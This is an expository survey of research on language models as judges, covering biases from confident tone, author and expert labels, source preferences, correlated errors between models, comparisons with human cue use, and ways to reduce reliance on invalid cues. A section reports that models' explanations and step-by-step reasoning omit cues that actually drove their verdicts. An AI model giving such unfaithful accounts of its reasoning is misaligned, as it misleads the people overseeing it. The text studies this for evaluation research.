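In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether confident phrasing affects model judges. The judges compared two summaries of a document, one of which the researchers had rewritten in a more assertive tone while trying to keep the facts the same. When the judges gave a direct verdict, the rewrite raised that summary's share of verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points. All five judges were small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the figures have no confidence intervals. Tapwal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, in which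 model judges marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Lukassen and colleagues tested the 2026 judges on emotional tone but not assertiveness, so their results don't show whether assertiveness affects current models.

Outside such experiments, a preference for confident answers may be reasonable. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer questions using words such as "possible" and "almost certain", then converted the words to numbers using people's ratings of their meanings. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the more certain answers were more often correct. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, certainty predicted correctness worse than chance. So these words are usually a valid cue to whether a model's answer is right, although words of certainty did not predict outcomes on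 the speed dates.

Words like "probably" are an unreliable cue to a model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models have trouble using different words for different levels of internal confidence, and that the level a word indicates changes with the task and its difficulty. A judge would therefore have to learn what "probably" means for each model and each kind of question.

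### When a rewrite changes more than the cue

Rewriting a text to sound more assertive may also change what it claims. "The drug causes headaches" is a stronger claim than "the drug may cause headaches", and the evidence may support only the weaker one, so a judge that prefers one to the other could be responding to accuracy rather than confidence. Similarly, deleting "really" from the transcript of a date shortens the turn and may remove a sign of surprise or interest.

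The largest effect in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues came from rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. An older model, GPT-4-Turbo, did the rewriting, and the share of verdicts for that answer fell by 55 to 77 percentage points in the 2026 judges. But both answers in these pairs were correct, and the better one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. A sad or angry rewrite can easily make an answer less clear, in which case the judge is right to change its verdict.

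Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in whether the language models changed their verdicts, so some rewrites changed almost every model's verdict and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that either the items with the most changes are hard for every model or their rewrites altered more than the tone. People could test which explanation is right by rating the clarity of each version.

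Labels avoid the problem because the text stays the same. Chae and colleagues controlled the text further by having every judge score combinations of the same fixed story sentences, so no model's writing style could identify it. But a label also adds a sentence to the prompt, so Lukassen and colleagues compared notes saying that an assistant was, for example, a woman or a refugee with a note saying "software engineer". The identity notes changed no more verdicts than the neutral one. Without that control, a few changed verdicts might have looked like prejudice. The result doesn't show that the models treat these groups fairly, because identity in real texts shows in names or dialect, not in a sentence about the assistant.

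### Is it a mistake to trust the expert?

A changed verdict proves that the cue affects the judge, but not that the cue is invalid. Experts usually explain things better than strangers, and an answer about medicine from 1950 is probably out of date, so a judge that can't fully assess an answer may do well to consider who wrote it and when. In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, the labels had no validity because the researchers gave each label to both texts in turn, but the judge had no information that would reveal this.

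Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether models follow a group's answer when it does not predict the correct one. Four models from 2024 and 2025 answered yes-or-no questions after reading that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given a certain answer. For each kind of group, that answer was right for a random half of the questions. On their own, the models had answered 88 to 96% of these questions correctly. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer to 37% of reading questions and 39% of questions that need several steps of reasoning. When the group was nine language models, the tested models repeated its wrong answer on about 16% of each type of question.

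This shows that the word "expert" can lead a model to a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that deferring is a bad policy. Each prompt stood alone, so the models could not learn that the experts were right only half the time. If a model is 90% sure of "yes", one independent expert who says "no" and is right 90% of the time should lower its confidence to 50%, and a second should make "no" more likely. Nine such experts should make the model almost certain of "no", so by this reasoning the models deferred too little. The reasoning fails if the experts share a mistake, or if expertise adds nothing because a passage in the prompt already answers the question.

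The models' preferences for websites are easier to criticise, because the models could see what each item offered. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from a disfavoured one. This fell to 19% when the model had no clear preference between the sites, and to 2% when the better item came from the favoured site and the worse one from the disfavoured site.

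Some of this may be sensible guessing about facts the listing leaves out. The models sometimes explained that a favoured shop usually has low prices. When the researchers gave both products the same acceptable price, five models chose the favoured shop 3 to 28 percentage points less often. In three of the five, most of the preference remained. The shops might still differ in delivery or returns, which the experiment didn't measure.

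A cue that is valid in training can become invalid on new cases. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with made-up names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product in 70 to 75% of pairs where both products were equally good. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose its product in 25 to 29%. With an even split, they showed no preference. As in Laubrock's experiment with news texts, every training answer was correct, but the models still learned a rule that was useless on the new pairs.

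There is some evidence that models' trust in sources doesn't match how reliable those sources are. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed their minds more for popular sources than for reliable ones. The size of the change correlated at .09 with the sources' actual reliability and at .46 with the models' own estimates of it. This suggests that the models mostly misjudged which sources were reliable, rather than failing to act on their judgments. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, several models identified the source with the better record and ignored it.

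To test whether a judge is right to use expert labels, researchers would need real answers from experts and non-experts, independently checked for correctness. They could then compare the judge's accuracy with and without the true labels. If the labels raise accuracy, the judge is using a valid cue, and if they lower it, the judge gives the cue too much weight. None of the label experiments described here did this.

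### Can stated reasons reveal an invalid cue?

The results for Qwen3-235B on the Reddit answers show that a judge's explanations can mislead readers about what it relies on.

| Label | Net shift (points) | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Old or young author | 17 | 0% |
| Human or AI | 7 | 2% |
| Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

A reader of these explanations would rightly suspect that the date affected the verdicts, but would also suspect ethnicity, which had no clear effect, and miss the author's age, which did. For stories, the same model mentioned the date in only 5% of its explanations, although the date shifted those verdicts almost as much, by 29 points. Whether an explanation mentions a cue therefore doesn't show whether the cue affected the verdict.

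Newer models also mention cues that don't decide the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) compared the explanations models gave when they chose an answer with citations and when they declared a tie. GPT-5.5 sometimes mentioned the citations even when it declared a tie, and the paper distinguishes noticing a cue from using it. Claude Opus 5.5 did something similar with dates in the authorship tests by Desai and colleagues.

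An explanation can also change when the verdict doesn't. Tapwal and colleagues labelled one of two equivalent summaries as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarising program, then swapped the labels. Even when a judge gave the same verdict as it had without labels, most of its explanation was different. They put this change at about .75 to .81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to accept as the average distance they define, because it would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts were closer to opposites than to unrelated texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Either way, if the wording of a reason depends on a label that did not change the verdict, the reason is not a reliable record of how the judge decided.

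In the same study, the researchers showed the judges the wrong labels, recorded their verdicts and then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases. The experiment didn't test an irrelevant correction, so some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected, whatever the correction said.

Researchers mostly test whether reasoning models reveal the cues they use by planting hints in exam-style questions and reading the models' written thinking. Tapwal and colleagues summarise two of the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models followed hidden cues without mentioning them in their step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that more advanced reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint even when it had clearly influenced the answer. Checking for acknowledgment only in answers the cue influenced is a fairer test than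 the acknowledgment rate, which also counts explanations of verdicts the cue didn't affect.

Both results predate the models used as judges in 2026, some of which are harder to check. For two of the models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, users can't see the reasoning, only the short explanation that follows it.

A model's explanations can still help in choosing which cues to plant. ChatGPT's reasons for its speed-dating forecasts pointed to humour and smooth conversation, which no word list would have measured. A log of the judge's actions can help too. In the database case, the log showed that the judge had confirmed all 200 rows before it marked the job as failed, and a second model that reviewed the case attributed the verdict to too much trust in the expert's note. But the evidence that the note influenced the verdict came from the run without it.

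## When do models share human errors, and when do they make their own?

People share some of the errors described so far. They take long words as a sign that an AI wrote a text, and those who read the speed-date transcripts gave too much weight to positive words. How unusual a model's errors are depends on how well people use cues, which psychologists have measured in hundreds of tasks.

### How well do people weigh cues?

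In a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth averaged the terms of the lens model equation over 259 tasks, in which people had made almost 320,000 judgements. The version they published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from a larger set of papers. Kaufmann and colleagues left out tasks in which judges got feedback on how well they were doing, so their 49 tasks are a better comparison for language models, which usually judge without feedback.

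| Average | 259 tasks | 49 tasks without feedback | The same 49, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .55 | .39 | .45 |
| Matching index (G) | .81 | .63 | .77 |
| Consistency (Rs) | .80 | .77 | .85 |
| Predictability (Re) | .79 | .73 | .81 |

In the larger collection, the averages of G, Rs and Re multiply to .51. Perfect weights would raise that to .63 and perfect consistency to .64, so wrong weights and inconsistency lower people's accuracy by about the same amount. In the tasks without feedback, the product is .35. Perfect weights would raise it to .56 and perfect consistency only to .46, so wrong weights lower accuracy about twice as much as inconsistency does. The corrected averages can't be used for this calculation because they multiply to .53, well above the corrected accuracy of .45.

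Human judges give cues badly wrong weights in only a minority of tasks. The median G in the larger collection is .91, and at that level wrong weights reduce a judge's accuracy by only about a tenth from what perfect weights would give. G averaged .88 in tasks with two or three cues and .71 in tasks with more. Ordinary texts contain far more than three cues, so a G of .6 to .7 is a fairer human benchmark for a language model than .81. Most of the models that judged Laubrock's German chat messages were far below that range, with negative values of G.

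Expertise did not reliably help. In the tasks without feedback, G averaged .57 for experts and .69 for students, although the two groups mostly judged different things. The lowest average, .17, comes from four tasks in which 59 professionals interpreted polygraph records or predicted which patients or prisoners would become violent. It probably overstates their errors. Two of the three violence studies had 19 cues and only 40 patients, and 19 columns of random numbers would give an Re of about .70 with that few patients. Unless the researchers allowed for this, much of the supposedly correct weighting was due to chance, and no judge could have matched it.

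People also weigh cues much better on some subjects than on others. They seem to do fairly well when spotting lies and badly when spotting AI-written text. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's errors with the errors people make on the same task.

### What counts as a shared error?

To establish that a model and a person share an error, researchers must show that both use a cue in the same direction, that the cue does not predict the outcome, and that the two err on the same cases more often than the outcome explains. Without evidence of the third, both might use the cue slightly but make most of their errors for unrelated reasons.

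Two judges who can both predict an outcome will agree to some extent for that reason alone. If each judge's ratings correlate at .30 with the outcome and their errors are unrelated, their ratings will correlate with each other at .30 × .30 = .09. Any agreement above that comes from something else they share. Researchers can also check for shared errors by holding the outcome fixed. For example, they can look only at couples who did not match and see whether both judges overrated the same ones.

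Even when judges agree more than the outcome explains, they don't necessarily share an error, because they may rely on the same valid cue. In an invented example, one cue has a validity of .60, a second has none, and the two are unrelated. A human rater uses each cue at .50, which gives an accuracy of .30. The table compares two models with this rater, assuming that each shares only the two cues with the rater.

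| Model | Use of the valid cue | Use of the invalid cue | Accuracy | Agreement with the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .50 | .50 | .30 | .50 |
| B | .70 | .00 | .42 | .35 |

Half of model A's agreement with the rater comes from the invalid cue. Model B is more accurate but agrees with the rater less, so a developer who picked the model that best matched human ratings would pick the less accurate one.

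The same method gives a rough estimate for the speed dates. ChatGPT's forecasts correlated at .34 with the readers', and the actual matches account for less than .02 of that correlation. Both relied on positive tone, ChatGPT at .28 and the readers at .19, which could account for about .05 more if tone were unrelated to the other cues. ChatGPT and the readers share that error, but most of their agreement comes from something else.

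The human ratings that developers use to test model judges also reflect more than the quality they are supposed to measure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a set of chatbot replies in which people's ratings of correctness correlated at .94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness. A model could agree with those correctness ratings by reproducing people's general impression of each reply. In another set, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written an answer reproduced 68.1% of the human ratings, and none of the model judges did significantly better.

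### People trust a "human" label more than models do

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found an error that people made and models largely avoided. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice because it is traditional. The researchers told some participants that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and told the rest nothing about the author. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance, so the labels did not help predict whether a comment was logical.

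People rated the logically sound comments about the same under every label. But they gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label was "human", compared with 2.53 for "AI" and 2.40 without a label. The label "human with AI assistance" had the same effect as "human". Three models rated the same comments with the same labels, and their ratings of logic did not differ significantly between any two labels.

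| Judge | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.8 | 2.40 | about 1.4 |
| People, "human" label | about 3.8 | 3.35 | about .5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | .70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | .66 |

Without a label, people separated sound comments from fallacious ones at least as widely as any of the models did, so the models were not better at logic in general. People lost that advantage when they believed a human was the author. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they examined the arguments less closely.

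This result seems to conflict with the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, in which models favoured texts labelled as human. Those models had to choose between two texts, and a slight preference can decide a close choice while barely changing a rating on a 1-to-5 scale. The labels did have a small overall effect on the models' ratings in the fallacy experiment. Most of the models in the earlier experiments were also older. Nahar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to labels depends on the task and the model.

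People and the models also missed different fallacies. People were too lenient with hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, whereas the models were too lenient with appeals to nature and to tradition. The models gave false dilemmas some of their lowest ratings, so they did not share at least that error. The standard for judging both is an annotation of each comment, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that even expert annotators often disagree about the comments in this collection.

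### Which news sites are reliable?

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared how models and people judge the credibility of news sites. The benchmark was ratings from NewsGuard, whose evaluators score sites on criteria such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership, so the comparison measures agreement with experts. A test against outcomes might instead count how many of a site's stories later turned out to be false.

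Six models from 2024 and 2025 read the homepages of 2,286 English-language sites. They flagged as unreliable 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick also flagged about a third of the reliable sites. The models flagged reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation because the two often occur together in their training text. If so, political leaning might help predict NewsGuard's ratings across all sites but still mislead a model about a particular right-leaning site. They compared equal numbers of sites for every combination of leaning and reliability, so leaning did not predict reliability in their sample.

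Some of the models' agreement with the experts did not depend on the sites' content. On a measure that combines missed sites and false alarms, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored .78 when given only the web address and .86 when it read the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored .77 and .79, respectively. The models evidently already had information about many of the sites, which may include published expert ratings.

In a second experiment, 50 Italian speakers and a set of agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 27 Italian sites by the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The people's verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's. The agents flagged all the unreliable sites and many of the reliable ones, including 77% of the sites that people had called reliable.

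That disagreement is weak evidence that people and agents used different cues. A judge who flags most sites will contradict many of another judge's favourable verdicts, even if both use the same cues. Loru and colleagues compare the agents' excess suspicion with a human tendency to reject true information. Even if people and agents share that bias, they may have it for different reasons.

The criteria are better evidence of a difference between the agents and people. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put openness about ownership among their top three, whereas people rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. But these are stated priorities, and people's stated beliefs about lies were a poor guide to how they judge. NewsGuard also scores openness about ownership, so a judge who values it will agree with NewsGuard partly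 for that reason.

### When model judges fail together

Models share errors with one another much more clearly than with people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined four-option questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across pairs of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second set of tests, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

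Part of this similarity may come from the questions. A plausible wrong option will attract many judges who have nothing else in common, and people taking the same test might choose it too. The random baseline does not account for this.

Rao and Callison-Burch used a stricter baseline. They compared Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All four scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts on set criteria. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident wrong scores on graded scales from each of seven collections, 84 in all. The language models gave the same wrong score 96% of the time. To estimate the overlap that independent errors would produce, the researchers counted how often each language model gave that wrong score to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. The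 rate was 50%, so a general tendency to score harshly cannot explain the whole overlap.

Harsh scoring does explain most of the overlap in one collection of learners' essays. There, 36% of human raters' scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4% for Jev and each of the three language models. Some of the other supposed errors are disputable. Where several people had rated each text, the raters disagreed about the score in 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

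Models' errors can look more alike than they are when the human ratings used to measure them contain mistakes. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and a human's. Errors from different companies' models correlated at about .65. But any mistake in the human rating becomes part of both models' errors. If human mistakes varied as much as each model's own mistakes, the measured errors would correlate at .50 even if the models' own mistakes were uncorrelated.

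The same problem affects results for the most accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at .56. If 5% of the reference answers were wrong, and each model actually erred on 3% of the pairs, independently of the others, the models would appear to be right 92% of the time and their errors would correlate at about .59. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong reference answers by flipping up to 10% of them, and the correlation hardly changed. But they used weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few wrong reference answers made little difference.

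Whatever their cause, correlated errors reduce what a panel of judges can add. Hossain and colleagues express this as the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had a ρ of .21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three leading models had a ρ of .56, which makes them equivalent to 1.4. Adding more judges with that correlation could never raise the equivalent number above 1/.56, or about 1.8.

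Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference was significant when the test counted every vote as separate evidence, but not when it counted each pair of answers once.

A more diverse panel is not always more accurate. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number, which measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, to 3.8. But the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. Accuracy can fall as the effective number rises because some of the votes may come from poor judges. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

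Rao and Callison-Burch likewise found that no panel was significantly more accurate than its best member. They also simulated a system in which Jev answers when it is confident and passes other cases to a language model. Passing on a case can help only where the language model is right and Jev is wrong. With the cheaper language models, the system gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the best possible confidence threshold, chosen afterwards.

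Shared errors also matter outside testing. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received none. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable, so that figure is an upper limit on the harm from shared errors.

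### Inherited beliefs or misleading material?

When a model and a person make the same error, the model may have learned a human belief from its training text, or the material may mislead anyone who reads it. For example, a transcript leaves out laughter and tone of voice, so any reader may mistake teasing for a quarrel.

Judgements about AI authorship fit the inheritance explanation best. Long words were more typical of human authors both in the online profiles that people judged and in Laubrock's chat messages, so people and models must have already associated long words with AI before seeing those texts. The association need not have come from the same source. People may have read formal chatbot prose themselves, and the models' training data may have included both examples of such prose and opinions about it.

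In the fallacy experiment, models trained on human writing did not share people's trust in the "human" label, which does not fit well with the idea that models simply inherit human errors. The agents that judged news sites named criteria closer to those of professional fact-checkers than to those of ordinary readers. Both results would make sense if models mainly learn what people write about good judgement, which often differs from how people judge. This is only a conjecture, since neither experiment traced the models' behaviour to their training text.

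In lie detection, people's stated beliefs about cues such as detail differ from how they actually judge. Researchers could measure how a model uses these cues on statements that people have judged, and see whether it resembles people's stated beliefs or their verdicts.

Giving people more than a transcript to judge from would test the other explanation. Matz and colleagues already have ratings from people who watched the speed dates on video. If those viewers, unlike the readers, did not overrate positive words, the transcripts would partly explain the readers' mistake. If the viewers made the same mistake despite hearing the speakers, a shared belief would be a more likely cause.

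The most direct test of whether models learn an error from their training text would be to train two small models on the same data, but remove from one model's data any passages claiming, for example, that AI writing is formal. If only the model trained on those passages treated formal texts as AI-written, it would have learned the belief from them. Laubrock's training experiment was similar, but it changed example verdicts rather than statements of belief.

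Rao and Callison-Burch propose giving untrained people the same written criteria that the models received for scoring essays and replies. If these people make the same errors as the models, the criteria probably leave out conventions that the original raters knew. If they don't, the cause is more likely to be something the models share. This need not be a human belief, because models also learn from one another. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, showed the same pattern of shared errors, and its developers used GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of its training data. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three language models that made the same errors, belongs to the same family as Sol.

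## Can reliance on invalid cues be reduced?

Researchers can try to reduce a judge's reliance on invalid cues by changing which cues the judge uses, how much weight each cue gets, or how much the judge learns about actual outcomes. Each approach has improved some judgements by models or people. The gains vary with the judge and the material, and the approaches differ in how many cases with known outcomes they need.

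### Rate first, then combine

A model that weighs cues badly may still measure them well. It can then rate each cue separately, and a formula fitted to known outcomes can set the weights. Matz and colleagues tried this with the 13 qualities of a speed date that ChatGPT had rated, such as humour and smooth conversation. A regression on those ratings explained about twice as much of the variation in matching as ChatGPT's direct forecast did. ChatGPT produced both the ratings and the forecast from the same transcripts, so the gain probably comes mostly from better weights. Pooling 13 ratings also averages out some noise, which matters here because agreement on the ratings across ChatGPT's three runs was only .61.

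The direct forecast correlated at .12 with matching, so it explained about 1.4% of the variation. Doubling that share still explains very little and gives a correlation of about .17, well below the .31 that people reached by watching the videos.

Even .17 is probably too high an estimate for new dates, and Matz and colleagues report no test of this regression on new dates. Their comparison corrects for the number of ratings, but the corrected figure estimates how well the ideal weights would do. Weights fitted to 964 dates contain some error and will do worse. A standard formula for this loss puts the correlation on new dates at about .14, which would remove more than half of the gain. The students attended eight separate events, so the weights could be fitted on seven events and used to predict the matches at the eighth, repeating this for each event. That way, no student would be in both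 the data used to fit the weights and the data used to test them.

The idea of separating rating from weighing predates language models. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that people are good at choosing and rating the relevant cues but bad at combining them, and that simple formulas often predict better than the experts who supply the ratings, even when the formulas give every cue the same weight. Equal weights aren't fitted to the data, so they can't pick up chance patterns. For the speed dates, such a formula would add up the favourable ratings and subtract those for tension and mismatched interests. It would include smooth conversation, which didn't predict matching, but one useless rating among 13 does limited harm. A greater risk is that all 13 ratings reflect ChatGPT's overall impression of the date, in which case their sum would largely reproduce its forecast.

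### Judge by one good cue

Dropping cues can improve judgments even without a formula. In the first section's invented example, the letting agent predicted rent better from income alone (.30) than from income and polished style together (.21). Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this approach to lie detection in nine experiments, reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*.

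In two of the experiments, people read students' accounts of what they had just been doing on campus. Half of the students had staged the theft of an exam and lied about it. Some readers rated how truthful each account was. Others rated only how detailed it was, and the researchers classified accounts as true if their detail ratings were above a cut-off. The truthfulness ratings classified 50 to 52% of the accounts correctly, and the detail ratings 65 to 67%. The researchers set the cut-off in one experiment and applied it in the other, but both experiments used the same 64 accounts, so this tested the rule on new readers but not on new accounts. A further experiment with different accounts, in German, also found that detail ratings separated lies from truths and truthfulness ratings did not.

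The choice of cue matters. When people rated how often speakers looked away, their ratings barely differed between liars and truth-tellers. People were more accurate when they considered detail alone. In two experiments, they were right 58.9% and 66.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% and 59.1% for participants who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Hartwig and Bond's data show that people already tend to treat detailed accounts as true, so the instruction to consider only detail probably helped by making them ignore everything else.

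The rule can only work as well as its cue predicts whether an account is true. Trained coders counted an average of 38 details in the true German accounts and 26 in the lies, which corresponds to a correlation of about .43 between detail and truth. Across many studies, Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of only .20 for the number of details.

The rule did much worse when Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, applied it to 505 stories about events that the writers had either experienced or made up. Detail ratings ranked the true story above the made-up one in 58% of pairs, compared with 71 to 72% for the campus accounts. Noise may explain part of this drop, because about three people rated each story, whereas roughly 10 to 16 had rated each campus account. Direct ratings of truthfulness were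 again no better than guessing.

Using only one cue also leaves information unused. A small language model that the researchers trained on 4,542 other stories from the same collection classified 78% of the 505 stories correctly. The rule also stops working once liars write to get around it.

Nobody seems to have tested the same instruction on a language model. The closest evidence is in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), which reports that models, including GPT-4o, already cite a lack of specific detail as a sign of lying. In one set of reviews, all 67 that lacked detail were judged deceptive, although 13 were truthful. The instruction could still help models, since people also used detail before they received it. A fair test would have a model rate only the detail of each statement, have it rate the statement's truthfulness in a separate conversation, and compare how well the two ratings separate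 lies from truths. The result would depend on the material. Among the hotel reviews that Laubrock analysed, length and detail hardly predicted which were genuine, so judging by detail would help little there.

### Show labelled examples

Labelled examples give the model feedback without retraining. Laubrock put up to 16 labelled texts in the prompt before each text to be judged, half written by people and half by AI. The examples never came from the same source as the text being judged. Two examples hardly helped, but sixteen helped in most model conditions on the chats and reliably raised d' in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries.

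Some judgements of the chats remained reversed. The post-trained Qwen3, for example, rose only from −.80 to −.17. After 16 examples, the post-trained version was still less sensitive than its base model in all five comparisons. Laubrock concludes that examples can correct part of the problem, a mistaken idea of which properties indicate AI writing, but that this mistake doesn't account for the harm done by post-training. Every example had its correct label, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the labels rather than from seeing more texts of the same kind.

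A few examples may achieve so little because a small set can easily mislead a model about which way a cue points. The best cues in the chats correlated with authorship at only about .20. If scores on such a cue are bell-shaped, comparing one human message with one AI message will point the wrong way about 39% of the time. Comparing the averages of eight messages of each kind will still do so about 21% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 65 messages in total. These figures don't predict a model's accuracy, because it can combine several cues and already has some information about how people and machines write. Laubrock averaged results over four different sets of examples for each condition, which a user with a single set can't do.

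Long texts limit the method further. OLMo 2 can read only 4,096 tokens at once, so 16 textbook summaries didn't fit in its prompt.

### Restate the evidence and give a weighting rule

Zhang and colleagues found, using sources with different track records, that some models can identify a good cue but do not use it. They tried to correct this in three Qwen models with four additions to the prompt, none of which contained new evidence. The first was irrelevant text. The second restated the relevant facts in prose, and the third arranged the same facts by source. The fourth combined the arranged facts with a general principle for weighing evidence that was worded identically for every scenario.

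The table gives the results for the two larger models on all 500 scenarios, in percentage points. "Records" is the effect of swapping the two sources' track records, and "order" is the size of the effect of changing which report comes first in the text. Some entries are calculated from the published differences.

| Prompt | Records, Qwen3.5-27B | Records, Qwen3.6-27B | Order, Qwen3.5-27B | Order, Qwen3.6-27B |
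|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 26.7 |
| Irrelevant text added | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Facts arranged by source | 25.2 | 17.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Weighting rule added | 64.4 | 65.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The rule had the largest effect on the use of the records, adding 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other. It barely changed the effect of order, which had nearly disappeared by then. More than half of the order effect went away when the researchers added irrelevant text. Without that control, they would have attributed the whole drop to the restated facts. A drop in reliance on an invalid cue therefore doesn't prove that the model has understood the evidence better.

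By contrast, swapping the records never moved the choices of the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by more than 0.6 points, with or without the rule, even though it could usually identify the better source. Every addition to the prompt made it more sensitive to order. The rule also increased the effect of another cue, whether two reports came from separate observations, from 36.2 to 58.2 points. The same wording can therefore strengthen different cues in different models.

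Zhang and colleagues measured changes in choice and caution, but relying more on a cue need not lead to better decisions. The larger models did move in a sensible direction here. When nothing else favours either account, a judge who has to choose should always side with the source that has the better record, which would give an effect of 100 points. If a source that was right in seven of eight earlier reports contradicts one that was right in four of eight, and those rates still hold, this policy is right 87.5% of the time. But the scenarios were invented, so there are no outcomes to check this against, and a real source may have earned its record on easier questions.

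### When the setting changes

Each of these corrections assumes that certain cues are valid, which may not be true in a different setting. The clearest case is Laubrock's training experiment, in which training on correct answers about news texts improved judgements of other formal texts but reversed judgements of chats.

A specialised tool can have the same problem. Laubrock also tested EditLens, a detector trained on English texts to estimate how much an AI had edited them. On the German material, it ranked the AI text as more AI-like in 99% of pairs of textbook summaries, 73% of newspaper pairs and only 57% of chat pairs. Testing it on the summaries alone would not have revealed how much worse it did on the other texts.

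Transfer may also work in only one direction. The probes that Laubrock trained on the chats ordered the newspaper segments correctly, though weakly, with median d' values between .37 and .87, while the probes trained on news tended to put the chats in the wrong order. A correction that works after one change of setting may still fail after another, so the cases used to choose it should resemble those the model will judge.

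### How to check a model before relying on it

The following procedure uses outcomes to find errors, experiments to find their causes, and new cases to test any correction.

1. Collect cases with known outcomes from the setting where the model will be used. For lies, *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets* (2026) describes a searchable collection that could supply some. A model may have met public cases during training, so it is worth adding unpublished ones. Have the model rate every case on a graded scale and calculate the AUC. With 150 cases of each class, the 95% interval around an AUC of .50 extends about .07 in each direction, which is enough to detect a strong reversal but not a slight one.

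2. Score the cues without looking at the outcomes or the ratings, and compare each cue's validity with its use. Fit a simple formula or word-frequency classifier to the outcomes as well, and test it on cases left out of the fitting. If it does well and the model does badly, the material contains valid cues that the model misses or misreads. If both do badly, there may be little in the material to find, and a better prompt is unlikely to help.

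3. Plant the cues that look invalid or reversed. Change one at a time, keep the rest of the meaning the same, and repeat some prompts unchanged as a control.

4. Choose a remedy using these cases, then test it on new ones that played no part in the choice. Keep all texts by the same person, or derived from the same original, on one side of the split. Compare the corrected model with the uncorrected one and with the simple formula. If the formula predicts as well, it is the better choice, because anyone can see which cues it uses. Repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the kind of material changes.
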